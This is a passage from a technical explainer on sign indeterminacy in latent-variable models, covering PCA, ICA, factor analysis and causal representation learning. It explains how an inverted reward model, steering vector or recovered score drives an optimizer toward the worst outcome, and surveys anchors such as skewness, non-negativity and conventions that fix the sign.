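# Sign indeterminacy and the accidental inversion of a maximized objective

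## What is an undetermined sign, and why does it matter to an optimizer?

A statistical model has sign indeterminacy when a hidden quantity and its negative fit the data equally well. A researcher who runs such a model on a school's exam results may get one number for every pupil, with the strongest pupils at one end of the scale and the weakest at the other, but she cannot tell from the model alone which end is which. If she only wants to describe the class, this is a minor labelling problem that she can settle by looking at two exam scripts. It becomes dangerous when somebody gives the number, unchecked, to an optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for the option with the highest score. If the score is the negative of the intended one, the optimizer finds the worst option.

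The problem arises in practice in artificial intelligence. Developers train language models to maximize scores learned from people, and they adjust a model's behaviour by adding directions to its internal numbers. Both the score and the direction can end up with the wrong sign.

### Hidden quantities and the scores built on them

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a researcher infers from data that depend on it, as a psychologist infers anxiety from answers to a questionnaire. Identifiability is the extent to which the data and the model's assumptions determine such a variable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) strictly defines a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. The paper adds that identifiability is a property of the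 model and not of the estimation method, so a better algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

Their example of failure is a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive and tails otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 produces the same pattern of heads and tails as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, however long the run.

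The sign of μ is known here because the model includes the rule "positive means heads." If the observer did not know whether the computer reports heads for positive numbers or for negative ones, every run of tosses would fit a mean of μ with one rule and a mean of −μ with the other equally well. The same thing happens wherever the data depend on a hidden quantity only through its product with an unknown weight, since (−3) × (−2) equals 3 × 2. In such cases, the data do not determine the orientation, which is whether z or −z counts as more of the quantity that somebody wants. An anchor is any information or assumption that settles the orientation.

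An objective is the quantity that an optimizer makes as large as possible. The choice between maximizing something good and minimizing something bad is a convention. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, minimized loss, while Manski maximizes welfare; Wald's "risk" is expected welfare with a minus sign. Either convention works as long as everyone who works with the number uses the same one.

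When an objective is too hard to write down, developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human choices to score outputs. They then train another model to maximize that score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed labelers four possible continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They fitted a reward model to the picks, then trained a language model to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

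Such a score is a latent variable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual statistical model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no difference, so human comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. They do determine the sign, because negating every score would turn a predicted 90% preference for A into a predicted 10%, which the labelers' choices would contradict. The comparisons therefore anchor the sign of a reward model fitted to them, but that sign is correct only if people choose what they really prefer and the software records "preferred" and "rejected" the right way round.

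Engineers steer a model after training. A network's activations are the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, and a steering vector is a direction added to them to make a trait stronger or weaker. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes the most common method. The engineer collects texts that show the trait and texts that do not, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the average for the texts without the trait from the average for the texts with it. While the model writes, she multiplies this vector by a steering coefficient and adds the result to the activations. A positive coefficient should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it, but too large a coefficient of either sign makes the output incoherent.

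The labels on the piles determine which way this vector points, so swapping the piles reverses it. Other methods, such as principal component analysis, have no labels to set the direction. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the data vary most, but not which way along that line is positive. Torop and colleagues write of the "inherent ambiguity" in its orientation.

### What a maximizer does with the wrong sign

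The central fact is short. If an option has the highest value of z, it has the lowest value of −z, and the other way about. So whatever maximizes −z minimizes z:

argmax(−z) = argmin(z)

where "argmax" means the option at which a score is highest and "argmin" the option at which it is lowest.

A minus sign is only the simplest way to reverse an objective. If a function f that relabels each score z is strictly increasing, such as one that doubles every score or adds ten to it, higher scores still get higher labels, so maximizing f(z) picks the same option as maximizing z. If f is strictly decreasing, every comparison reverses, so maximizing f(z) picks the worst option. A decreasing function need not contain a visible minus sign. Lap time, for example, falls as average speed rises, so a program meant to pick the highest speed will pick the slowest driver if it is given lap times instead.

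Changing the scores assigned to outcomes can still change choices under risk, even if the new scores keep the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of 2 or 4 with an even chance of 0 or 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order within each pair, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3. For gambles, the relabellings that preserve an agent's preferences have the form a·u + b, where u is the original score and a must be positive. A negative a describes an agent with the opposite preferences.

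Suppose three outcomes have true scores of 2, 1 and −3. A maximizer with the right sign picks the outcome worth 2. With the wrong sign, the scores become −2, −1 and 3, so it picks the outcome worth −3. If a coin toss decides the sign, the average result is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, which is worse than the average of (2 + 1 − 3)/3 = 0 from picking an outcome at random. If a method gets the sign right with probability p, the average result is 5p − 3, so here it has to be right more than 60% of the time to beat a random pick.

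That threshold comes from how the outcomes in the example are distributed. An optimizer whose sign is set by a coin toss gets, on average, the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes, while a random pick gets the average of all the outcomes. The coin toss therefore does worse whenever the worst outcome is further below the average than the best is above it. Many real decisions are like this. For example, there are few ways to make a working power grid much better by tomorrow and many ways to ruin it.

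The sum above, however, uses the true scores, which the person choosing does not have. If she sees only the recovered scores and thinks both orientations equally likely, she must value every option at half of z plus half of −z, which is zero. In expectation, the score is then useless for choosing, however precisely the data have fixed its size. But if she knows that the worst outcomes lie further out than the best ones, she already has an anchor for the sign, because the longer tail of the recovered scores must be the bad end.

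The gap between what the right sign and the wrong sign deliver also never shrinks as a search widens, because adding options can only raise the best one found, lower the worst, or leave them unchanged. This gap is easy to calculate for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes the method as widely used. If true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected quality of the best of N draws grows roughly as the square root of 2 log N, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to this kind of sampling. The curve is symmetric, so the expected quality of the worst draw falls by the same amount.

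| Responses drawn (N) | Expected quality, right sign | Expected quality, wrong sign | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −1.54 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −2.51 | 5.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −3.24 | 6.48 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | −3.85 | 7.70 |

An optimizer that samples only one response has nothing to choose between, so the sign makes no difference. If it chooses from a thousand responses with the wrong sign, it will pick one from about the bottom thousandth of what the model can write. Sampling more responses keeps making the chosen response worse, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

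A merely inaccurate score does less damage than an inverted one. Suppose the score and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. Selecting the top of N responses by score then yields, on average, ρ times the gain from a perfectly accurate score with the right sign. At ρ = 0.5 the gain is halved, and at ρ = 0 the selected response is random, which wastes the effort but does no other harm. When ρ is negative, more search makes the result worse, and full inversion is the extreme case, ρ = −1. The optimizer's own record doesn't reveal the problem, because the number it maximizes rises in the same way whether it is z or −z. Only information from outside the search can show which it was.

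### Undetermined, misread and flipped signs

Inversion occurs when an optimizer decreases a quantity that somebody meant it to increase, or the reverse. Three different failures can cause it, and they may look identical from the outside.

A sign is undetermined when both orientations fit all the evidence equally well. A compass needle that has lost its paint still settles along the north–south line, but watching it for a year will not show which end points north. Economists have had a precise account of this problem since Tjalling Koopmans separated identification from statistical error in 1949. As Manski summarizes the distinction, statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, whereas an identification problem can be solved only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. For the needle, one sunrise is enough to show which end is north. An undetermined sign therefore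 needs an anchor, meaning an assumption or a new kind of data that fixes the orientation, and money spent on a larger sample of the same data is wasted.

Other inversions come from a misread sign, where the evidence could settle the orientation but the method picks the wrong one. For example, a visitor who has never seen golf looks at the leaderboard and takes the player with the most strokes for the leader. The prize-giving would have corrected him, as would a minute spent watching what the players were trying to do. Something similar can happen in steering, where Torop and colleagues found vectors that line up well with a trait and yet suppress it when added. Seeing more leaderboards won't help the visitor, because he will misread each one in the same way and grow more confident. He needs a better rule for reading them, or a check of his current rule against cases where he can see the result.

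A sign is flipped when people know the correct orientation but the code, data or hardware applies the opposite. For example, a householder correctly sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, but the electrician has crossed two wires, so the heating comes on when the room is too warm. More data or better inference wouldn't help her, because the fault is in the wiring. Ziegler and colleagues report the same kind of mistake at OpenAI, where a code change flipped the sign of a reward model's score.

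Their paper also contains a harmless sign error. Its formula for the reward model's loss, which training should minimize, is missing a minus sign. As printed, the formula is the logarithm of the probability of the labelers' choice, which training should make large. Anyone who coded it that way and minimized it would get a reward model that gives its lowest scores to the text labelers like best. The error evidently didn't affect the actual training, since labelers preferred the text of the model trained for positive sentiment to the original model's in 88% of comparisons. Inspection or a trial run on a case with a known answer can find errors like this one.

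An engineer can expose all three failures by giving the finished system two outcomes whose ranking is beyond dispute and checking which it ranks higher. But the test does not show which failure occurred, and whether a repair lasts depends on the cause. Multiplying the score by −1 looks like a complete repair in every case. For crossed wires or a coding error it is one, until somebody finds the original mistake and corrects that too, which inverts the score again. A system can therefore behave well because it contains two sign errors that cancel, and removing only one will invert it. If the sign was undetermined, the repair may not survive even the next run, because fitting the same model again can return the opposite orientation with the same fit to the data, and the −1 that corrected the old score will invert the new one.

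## Which methods recover a hidden variable only up to its sign?

Most methods that recover hidden variables from unlabelled data cannot determine the sign, nearly always because a matching change in an unknown weight or function cancels the flip. The methods differ in how much else they leave undetermined.

### Principal component analysis

Suppose a school has marks from two exams. The marks in each exam have a variance of 2, and the covariance between them is 1, so the covariance matrix Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The variance along a direction v, which principal component analysis maximizes, is

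vᵀΣv / vᵀv

For v = (1, 1), Σv is (3, 3), so the numerator is 3 + 3 = 6, the denominator is 2, and the variance is 3. For v = (−1, −1), Σv is (−3, −3), but the numerator is still 6 and the variance is still 3. For v = (1, −1), the variance is 1. The total variance is 4, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each explain three quarters of it. v and −v always give the same variance because v appears twice in the numerator, so the two minus signs cancel.

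Scores along either direction also reproduce the marks equally well. With both directions scaled to length one, a pupil who is 2 marks above average in both exams scores 2.83 along (1, 1) and −2.83 along (−1, −1). Multiplying either score by its own scaled direction gives (2, 2), which is 2 marks above average in both exams. Which direction a program returns depends on the details of its numerical routine.

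The directions found this way are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. As Hyvärinen and colleagues note, this decomposition is unique, apart from the order and signs of the eigenvectors, only if the eigenvalues differ. Here they are 3 and 1. If Σ had rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), the variance would be 2 in every direction, so there would be no best line.

### Factor analysis

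Factor analysis starts from an explicit model of where the data came from:

x = As + n

In the model x = As + n, x is the list of observed marks, s is the list of hidden factors, A is the matrix of weights connecting them, and n is noise. In the classical version, the factors are uncorrelated and each has a Gaussian distribution with a variance of one. With a single factor s and weights a, only the sign is undetermined, since a·s = (−a)(−s).

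With two factors the trouble is worse. Let s₁ be verbal ability and s₂ mathematical ability. Now replace them with (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are also uncorrelated bell curves with a variance of one, and with suitably adjusted weights they produce exactly the same distribution of marks. The same holds for any orthogonal matrix U, meaning any rotation or reflection, because

As = (AUᵀ)(Us)

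and Us has the same distribution as s. A reflection can reverse one factor and leave the other alone, while a rotation by 180 degrees reverses both. Hyvärinen and colleagues write out the probability of the data for the simplest case, with no noise and an orthogonal A, and A drops out of the formula altogether.

A rotation can be anywhere from harmless to disastrous for an optimizer, depending on its angle. A factor rotated by θ away from the true one has a correlation of cos θ with it, so it is useless at 90 degrees and inverted at 180. At 45 degrees it may be (s₁ − s₂)/√2, where s₁ is verbal ability and s₂ is numerical ability. A school that admitted pupils by that score would select those who are good with words and bad with numbers.

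### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis removes the rotation by making the stronger assumption that the hidden variables are statistically independent and, with at most one exception, not Gaussian. Its standard illustration is the cocktail party problem, which Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues describe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021). Several people talk at once, each microphone records a different mixture of their voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. The model is x = As, where s now holds the voices, or "sources".

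This helps because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. An algorithm can therefore look for the combinations of recordings that are least like a bell curve, and those turn out to be the individual voices. But a signal and its negative are equally far from a bell curve, so the search cannot tell them apart. The algebra is one line:

x = As = (−A)(−s)

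The sign of each voice can also flip on its own. Suppose the first voice reaches the two microphones with weights (2, 1) and the second with weights (1, 3), and at some instant the voices have values 3 and −1. The microphones record 2·3 − 1 = 5 and 3 − 3 = 0. If the first voice were −3 and its weights were (−2, −1), the microphones would record the same values. The reversed voice is still independent of the other one, so this solution meets every assumption of the model. With ten voices, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs fit equally well.

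Pierre Comon proved in 1994 exactly how much this method can recover. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, restate his theorem. Let there be as many recordings as sources, let A be invertible, and let the sources be independent, none of them constant. Then A is determined, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Any other solution has the form

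B = APD, with sources r = D⁻¹Pᵀs

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the sources, and D is a diagonal matrix, which rescales them. The diagonal entries of D can be any numbers except zero, so they may be negative.

The sign remains undetermined even after the scale is fixed. Researchers usually begin by "whitening" the recordings, a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. As Gresele and colleagues explain, this still leaves any orthogonal transformation open, as in factor analysis. Independence then reduces the orthogonal transformation to a product DP of a diagonal matrix D and a permutation matrix P. Since DP must be orthogonal, every diagonal entry of D is +1 or −1, so only the sign and order remain undetermined.

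In *R-Estimation for Asymmetric Independent Component Analysis*, Hallin and Mehta (2013) include sign changes, reordering and rescaling among the operations that leave the model unchanged. To get a single answer, they choose one matrix from each set of equivalent ones by a rule about the size and sign of its entries. This rule is a convention and provides no information about the true signs of the sources.

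The ambiguity also remains in the harder case where there are more sources than microphones. Wang and Seigal show that, for almost every mixing matrix, ten microphones are enough to determine the weights of up to 45 sources, except for their scale and sign.

### Nonlinear models

If the mixing is an arbitrary smooth function, x = f(s), independence is no longer enough even to separate the sources, so the model needs further assumptions. Gresele and colleagues describe a construction, due to the mathematician Georges Darmois, that turns any such data into independent components that may still be mixtures of the true sources.

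Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, add a second observed variable u, such as a class label or the time at which each data point was recorded. Their method is built on the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One of them, the encoder, summarizes each data point in a few hidden numbers, and the other, the decoder, rebuilds the data point from those numbers. Given u, the hidden variables must be independent, and in the simplest case each has a density of the form

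p(z | u) ∝ Q(z) · exp(λ(u) · T(z))

The function T, called the sufficient statistic, is the feature of z whose distribution shifts as u changes, and λ(u) sets how far it shifts. If Q is a bell curve, u changes the average of z when T(z) = z and the spread of z when T(z) = z².

The theorem needs a decoder that never maps two hidden states to the same output, a technical condition on the noise, and enough variety in u. With n hidden variables and k statistics for each, λ must vary in sufficiently different ways across nk + 1 values of u. Khemakhem and colleagues then show that any model which fits the data perfectly recovers the true statistics up to an invertible linear map. Under further smoothness conditions, and with either two or more statistics per variable or a single one that is not monotone (neither always rising nor always falling), the linear map no longer mixes variables. Each recovered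 variable z then matches one true variable z*, and apart from constants

T*(z*) = T(z)

where T* is the true statistic and T the recovered one. This is recovery up to a component-wise transformation. The paper originally made the same claim for discrete data, but its authors later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

When T is not monotone, T(z) does not always determine z. For example, T(z) = z² describes a recording whose loudness varies from minute to minute while the sound wave stays centred on zero. The theorem gives z² = (z*)², so z is either z* or −z*. A wave and its mirror image are equally loud, so variation in loudness cannot distinguish them. Hyvärinen and colleagues likewise write that the simplest models of this kind recover only the squares of the components. As long as the map between the true and recovered variables is continuous and invertible, the sign cannot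 switch from one data point to the next, so the variable has either the correct sign everywhere or the opposite sign everywhere.

A monotone statistic does not determine the sign either. If T(z) = z, the data depend on the product λ(u)·z, which equals (−λ(u))(−z), so a variable that averages +2 for one class and −1 for another fits no better than one that averages −2 and +1. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that, if the hidden variables are Gaussian and only their means change with u, the theorem cannot be strengthened to separate the variables, which is the same rotation problem found in factor analysis.

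Other work uses the time order of the data in place of a label. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, hidden signals can each be recovered up to a monotone function if they depend strongly enough on their own past and are far enough from Gaussian. They add that the overall sign of each signal remains unidentifiable.

Researchers in this field usually score experiments in a way that hides sign errors. Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with five hidden variables and 40 time segments of 1,000 points each. The average correlation between true and recovered variables was above 95%, while three other kinds of autoencoder failed to recover the variables well. Researchers normally take the absolute value when they compute such a score, because a perfectly recovered but inverted variable has a correlation of −1, so a method can score near 100% even if it inverts every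 variable.

### Causal representation learning

The methods above treat hidden variables as independent, or at least independent given u. In causal representation learning, the variables can affect one another, and the goal is to recover both the variables and the cause-and-effect relationships between them. This usually requires data from interventions, where something has disturbed one of the hidden variables.

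*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the linear case. It suggests that the hidden variables could represent the internal state of a cell, with each intervention exposing the cell to a different small molecule that disrupts one mechanism. The main theorem requires data without interventions, plus data from one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, which cuts that variable off from its causes. These data determine the causal graph and every parameter, up to a reordering of the variables. If any variable lacks an intervention, recovery fails for some models.

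This theorem allows only reordering because its assumptions already fix the sign. Squires and colleagues compute each hidden variable as a weighted sum of the observed ones and require the weight with the largest absolute value to equal 1. Each hidden variable therefore increases with the observed feature that has this weight. If that feature is a gene that slows growth, a variable that tracks growth comes out with its sign reversed. They prove in a separate proposition that, before this convention is applied, their algorithm recovers the directions only up to a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s.

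Reversing the sign of a hidden variable also reverses its apparent effects. Suppose z₂ = 0.8z₁ + noise, so raising z₁ raises z₂. If a method recovers −z₁ instead of z₁, the same equation becomes z₂ = −0.8(−z₁) + noise, and a reader of the recovered graph would conclude that raising the first variable lowers the second.

The most general result is in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023), which places no restriction on the shape of the causal relations and requires the mixing function only to be smooth and invertible. For two hidden variables, the result requires data without interventions, one perfect intervention on each variable, and a condition that rules out coincidences between the mechanisms. For any known number of variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough if the researcher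 knows which pairs of datasets share a target, even without knowing what the target is. The variables are then recovered up to a reordering and a separate smooth function of each variable, with a smooth inverse.

A continuous, invertible function on the number line must either increase everywhere or decrease everywhere, because otherwise it would take some value twice. The theorem allows both cases, so φ may be a decreasing function such as φ(v) = −v or φ(v) = −v³ − v.

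The decoder absorbs the change. Let f be the true function from a hidden variable v to the data, and let the recovered variable be z = φ(v). Define a new decoder that first undoes φ and then applies f:

f̃(z) = f(φ⁻¹(z)), so f̃(φ(v)) = f(v) = x

Suppose v is the brightness of a lamp and x is a photograph of the room. One model could store v, and another could store darkness, z = −v, and use a decoder that draws the room at brightness −z. Both models produce the same photographs.

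Interventions do not help determine a variable's sign, as von Kügelgen and colleagues prove. For any intervention on the true variables, there is one on the same number of recovered variables that produces the same data. The photographs look the same whether someone sets the lamp's brightness at random around a high level or its "darkness" at random around a low level. To tell the two descriptions apart, a researcher would have to know that the lamp had been turned up, which the theorem does not assume.

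Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that a representation of this kind cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention. It does preserve the strength of each causal influence, which they measure by how much cutting the link between two variables changes the joint distribution. This quantity is never negative, so it can show that one variable strongly affects another, but not whether raising the first raises or lowers the second.

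When an optimizer chooses among outcomes that are certain, it matters only whether φ is increasing or decreasing, so one yes-or-no fact is missing for each variable. The shape of φ also matters if the optimizer has to trade one variable off against another.

| Method | Main assumptions | What is left open | Is the sign fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Distinct eigenvalues | Sign of each direction | No |
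| Factor analysis | Uncorrelated Gaussian factors with a variance of one | Any rotation or reflection | No |
| Linear independent component analysis (Comon's theorem) | Invertible mixing; independent sources, none constant, at most one Gaussian | Order, scale and sign | No |
| The same with more sources than recordings (Wang and Seigal) | As above, but for almost every mixing matrix up to a limit on the number of sources | Order, scale and sign of the weights; the sources themselves | No |
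| Nonlinear, with a label or time segment (Khemakhem and colleagues) | Variables independent given u; enough variety in u; two or more statistics, or one that is not monotone | Order and a component-wise transformation | No |
| Nonlinear, with time series (Hyvärinen and colleagues) | Independent signals that depend on their own past and are sufficiently non-Gaussian | Order and a monotone function of each signal | No |
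| Linear causal model (Squires and colleagues) | Linear mixing; one perfect intervention per variable | Order | By convention only |
| General causal model (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Smooth invertible mixing; one or two perfect interventions per variable | Order and an invertible function of each variable | No |

### Why papers call the sign harmless

Specialists know about the sign indeterminacy and seldom worry about it. Hyvärinen and colleagues call order, scale and sign "rather trivial indeterminacies", and Khemakhem and colleagues also count a sign flip as trivial. Gresele and colleagues write of "tolerable ambiguities". These descriptions are right for the purposes of those papers.

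The sign of a recovered score does not affect predictions fitted from it. Suppose a school uses its recovered score z to predict university marks, and the best formula is 60 + 4z. If the score had come out with the opposite sign, the same fitting procedure would have produced 60 − 4z, and every pupil's prediction would be unchanged. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a similar approach in neuroscience, where researchers learn components from a large unlabelled dataset and then train a simple classifier on a small labelled one. Training on the labels gives the classifier's weights the right signs for the components, whichever signs the components have.

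Grouping pupils by score is safe because reversing every sign leaves the distances between scores unchanged. Scores of −2, −1.8 and 1.9 form the same two groups as scores of 2, 1.8 and −1.9. Compression and noise removal are also safe. They use each component only after multiplying it by its own weights, and reversing the component also reverses the weights, so the two minus signs cancel.

The sign matters when somebody uses the variable directly, with no later step that could correct it, for example to rank pupils by score or to treat every patient whose score exceeds a threshold. Averaging two runs can also go wrong, because if one returns z and the other −z, the average is zero. A classifier trained on the components from one run can fail if somebody later refits the components and keeps the old weights, because the new components may have the opposite sign.

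Maximization is the extreme case because it uses the variable directly and searches for its most extreme value. Squires and colleagues applied their method to 90,000 lung-cancer cells carrying 83 different mutations of one gene. From such data, a team could recover a hidden variable that tracks how fast the cells divide, then search a library of compounds for the one that lowers it most. If the sign is wrong, the search returns the compound that speeds up division the most. The same variable would still predict growth rates well in a model that fits a weight to it, because the weight can be positive or negative.

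## What can fix the sign of a recovered variable?

To orient a recovered variable, a researcher only needs to know whether its sign is flipped, but she needs an anchor to determine this. A false anchor can be worse than none, because she will then use an inverted variable with confidence.

### Skewness

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, give a general account of where ambiguities come from. Their model has a hidden variable Z with some distribution, and a generator, which is the function that turns Z into data. An ambiguity is a transformation of Z that a change of generator can cancel, so that the data keep the same distribution. They prove that the set of all such ambiguities is

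A(M) = A(F) ∩ A(P)

A(F) contains the transformations that a switch between two permitted generators can cancel. A(P) contains those that turn one permitted distribution of Z into another. A transformation is an ambiguity only if it belongs to both sets, so restricting either the permitted generators or the permitted distributions can remove it.

If she fixes the distribution of Z in advance, A(P) contains only the transformations that leave that distribution unchanged. For a bell curve centred on zero, these include reflection (replacing z with −z), so the sign remains undetermined. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) similarly calls the two-sidedness of principal component analysis "fine" when the data look the same in both directions. This symmetry is fine for describing the data, but it is the worst case for an optimizer because the shape of the data offers no clue to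 the sign.

If the data depend linearly on z, knowing that z is exponentially distributed fixes its sign, because the exponential distribution is skewed. With mean 1, it has no values below zero and a long tail to the right. Its reflection has the long tail on the left, and no shift or stretch by a positive amount will turn one into the other. The usual measure of skewness is the average cube of the standardized variable, which is 2 for this distribution, −2 for its reflection and 0 for any symmetric distribution.

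Skewness can fix the sign of a recovered variable if the researcher knows which way the quantity she wants is skewed. Household wealth has its long tail at the rich end, so a wealth score recovered from lists of possessions should have its long tail at the top. Applying the same rule to marks in an easy exam would reverse the score, because those marks bunch near the maximum and trail off towards the weakest pupils. Hallin and Mehta mention that constraints on the scale and asymmetry of each source would settle the signs in independent component analysis, although they use a convention instead. Logic can also supply an asymmetry. "A and B" is never more likely to be true than A alone, which can show which end of a recovered truth score means "true".

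The sign of a slight skewness is easy to get wrong in a small sample. For a variable close to a bell curve, the standard error of the measured skewness is about √(6/n), where n is the number of observations. With a true skewness of 0.1 and 100 observations, the standard error is 0.24, and the measured skewness has the wrong sign about one time in three. With 10,000 observations, the sign is hardly ever wrong.

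More data cannot help if the generator is too flexible. Consider this function:

g(z) = −log(1 − e^(−z))

It is decreasing, so it reverses the order of all values, sending 3 to about 0.05 and 0.05 to about 3. Yet if z is exponential with mean 1, so is g(z). A neural network that can learn any smooth generator can compensate for g as easily as for a minus sign, so the known skewness no longer determines the sign. Xi and Bloem-Reddy write that some such transformation almost always exists. One of their remedies is to allow only increasing generators. With a single hidden variable, this means assuming that more of the hidden quantity always produces more of the observed one, and that assumption then determines the sign.

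### Non-negativity

Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table of data as the product of two smaller tables, neither of which may contain a negative number. A chemist might use it to analyze the light absorbed by mixtures of dyes, where one table gives the amount of each dye and the other gives its absorption spectrum. Reversing the signs in both tables would leave the product unchanged, but the constraint rules this out because the amounts of dye would be negative.

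Sparse autoencoders use half of this constraint. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. In the usual design, the amount of each direction cannot be negative, but the direction itself may contain negative numbers, and the network also learns a constant offset b. That offset leaves a loophole. If a feature z runs from 0 to 1 along a direction d, then

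b + z·d = (b + d) + (1 − z)·(−d)

The right-hand side describes the same activations with a feature for the absence of the trait, 1 − z, which is also never negative. The choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which increases with the feature's value. If the trait appears in 5% of texts, z averages 0.05 and 1 − z averages 0.95, so training favours z. If it appears in 95% of texts, as politeness might in customer-service transcripts, training favours a feature for rudeness. The penalty thus tends to make the rarer state the positive one, regardless of which state an engineer wants.

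Non-negativity can also fix the sign of each recovered variable but leave unclear which variable is which. In a mixture of two dyes whose shares add up to one, the method recovers both shares with the correct sign, but without labels. Because one share falls exactly as the other rises, a chemist who wants more of the red dye and maximizes the wrong share gets the least red mixture.

Economists face a similar choice when they combine several outcomes into one index. Lau (2026), in *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes*, counted 30 articles published in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2024 that used principal component analysis for this. The method can give some outcomes negative weights. If a wealth index gives cows a negative weight, a household with more cows counts as poorer, and a cash transfer that increased every asset could appear to reduce wealth.

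Lau re-examined a study of cash transfers in Ghana during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had combined six outcomes into an index of social distancing. The transfers had a positive effect on the index, significant at the 1% level, although no single outcome showed an effect at that level. This was partly because the outcome with the most negative effect also had the most negative weight, so it increased the estimated effect on the index. When Lau required non-negative weights and made no assumptions about the relative quality of the outcomes, the estimate was smaller and not significant even at the 10% level. It became significant at the 5% level under one of his criteria only when he gave two outcomes much less weight and assumed that they were more biased than the others.

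Lau's remedy requires that someone who knows what each question measures has already coded every outcome so that higher means better. That coding fixes the sign. If "days with visitors" is not reverse-coded, a non-negative weight counts having visitors as social distancing.

### Conventions

A convention picks one of the two orientations by a fixed rule, so that everyone who analyses the same data gets the same answer. *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007) shows why this is useful. The singular value decomposition is the calculation behind most principal component analysis. Two standard MATLAB routines, given the same small table, returned the first three pairs of singular vectors with opposite signs. Bro and colleagues also repeatedly drew 200 images from a set of 265 face photographs and computed the singular vectors, which are face-like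 patterns called eigenfaces. On some runs the second eigenface, and occasionally the third, came out as a photographic negative.

Such flips also distort estimates of uncertainty, which statisticians often make by refitting a model to many resampled versions of the data and seeing how much the results vary. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) points out that if the sign flips between refits, the interval for a weight can include zero even when the weight's size barely changes. To prevent this, the paper compares each refitted component with the original and reverses it if the two point in opposite directions.

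A common convention makes the largest entry of each vector positive. Bro and colleagues call this ad hoc and propose that a vector should point the same way as most of the data it represents. For a vector u and data columns x₁, x₂ and so on, they choose the sign that makes this sum positive:

S = Σⱼ sign(uᵀxⱼ) · (uᵀxⱼ)²

Each term is positive if that column points the same way as u and negative if it points the opposite way, and columns that line up strongly count for more. The algorithm does the same for the rows with the matching vector. If the two sums disagree in sign, it takes the sign of the one with the larger absolute value. The journal version of the article misprinted the step that combines the sums (Step 3), as Bro, Acar and Kolda reported in an *Erratum* (2008).

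Bro and colleagues designed their rule to make the vector represent the data, and they never claim that it finds the better end. One of their own examples is a table of ten countries' consumption of liquor, wine and beer, their life expectancy and their rate of heart disease. Every number is positive, but MATLAB returned a first vector whose entries were all negative, and the rule reverses it. The weights are then 0.008 for liquor, 0.068 for wine, 0.321 for beer, 0.320 for life expectancy and 0.889 for heart disease. With these weights Russia scores highest, at about 360, and Mexico lowest, at about 72. A health ministry that mistook the score for a measure of healthy living and copied the top country would copy Russia, which has the most heart disease and the shortest life expectancy in the table. With MATLAB's original sign, the top country would have been Mexico.

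The rule can also become unstable. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting each variable's average, after which the positive and negative terms in the sum over the rows may nearly cancel. Bro and colleagues warn that the sign is arbitrary when the total is close to zero. If the terms don't cancel, the sign depends on which tail is longer. Scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 give 9 − 3 = 6, so the single extreme case becomes the positive end. When the worst outcomes are further from the average than the best ones, the positive end is the one an optimizer should avoid.

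A rule of the same form becomes an anchor when it uses a known fact about the quantity. *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (2021) discusses recordings of the brain's electrical activity, in which a response called the P3 can come out upside down. The tutorial suggests making the electrode with the largest value positive, which is a convention. It adds that a researcher could instead require the response to be positive 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, which is an anchor because it relies on what physiologists already know about the P3. The tutorial also suggests reversing any person's signal that disagrees with the group average, but warns that this can bias a later test of whether the group's signal differs from zero, since the researcher has already pushed everyone's signal towards one side.

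### Assuming that most sources are right

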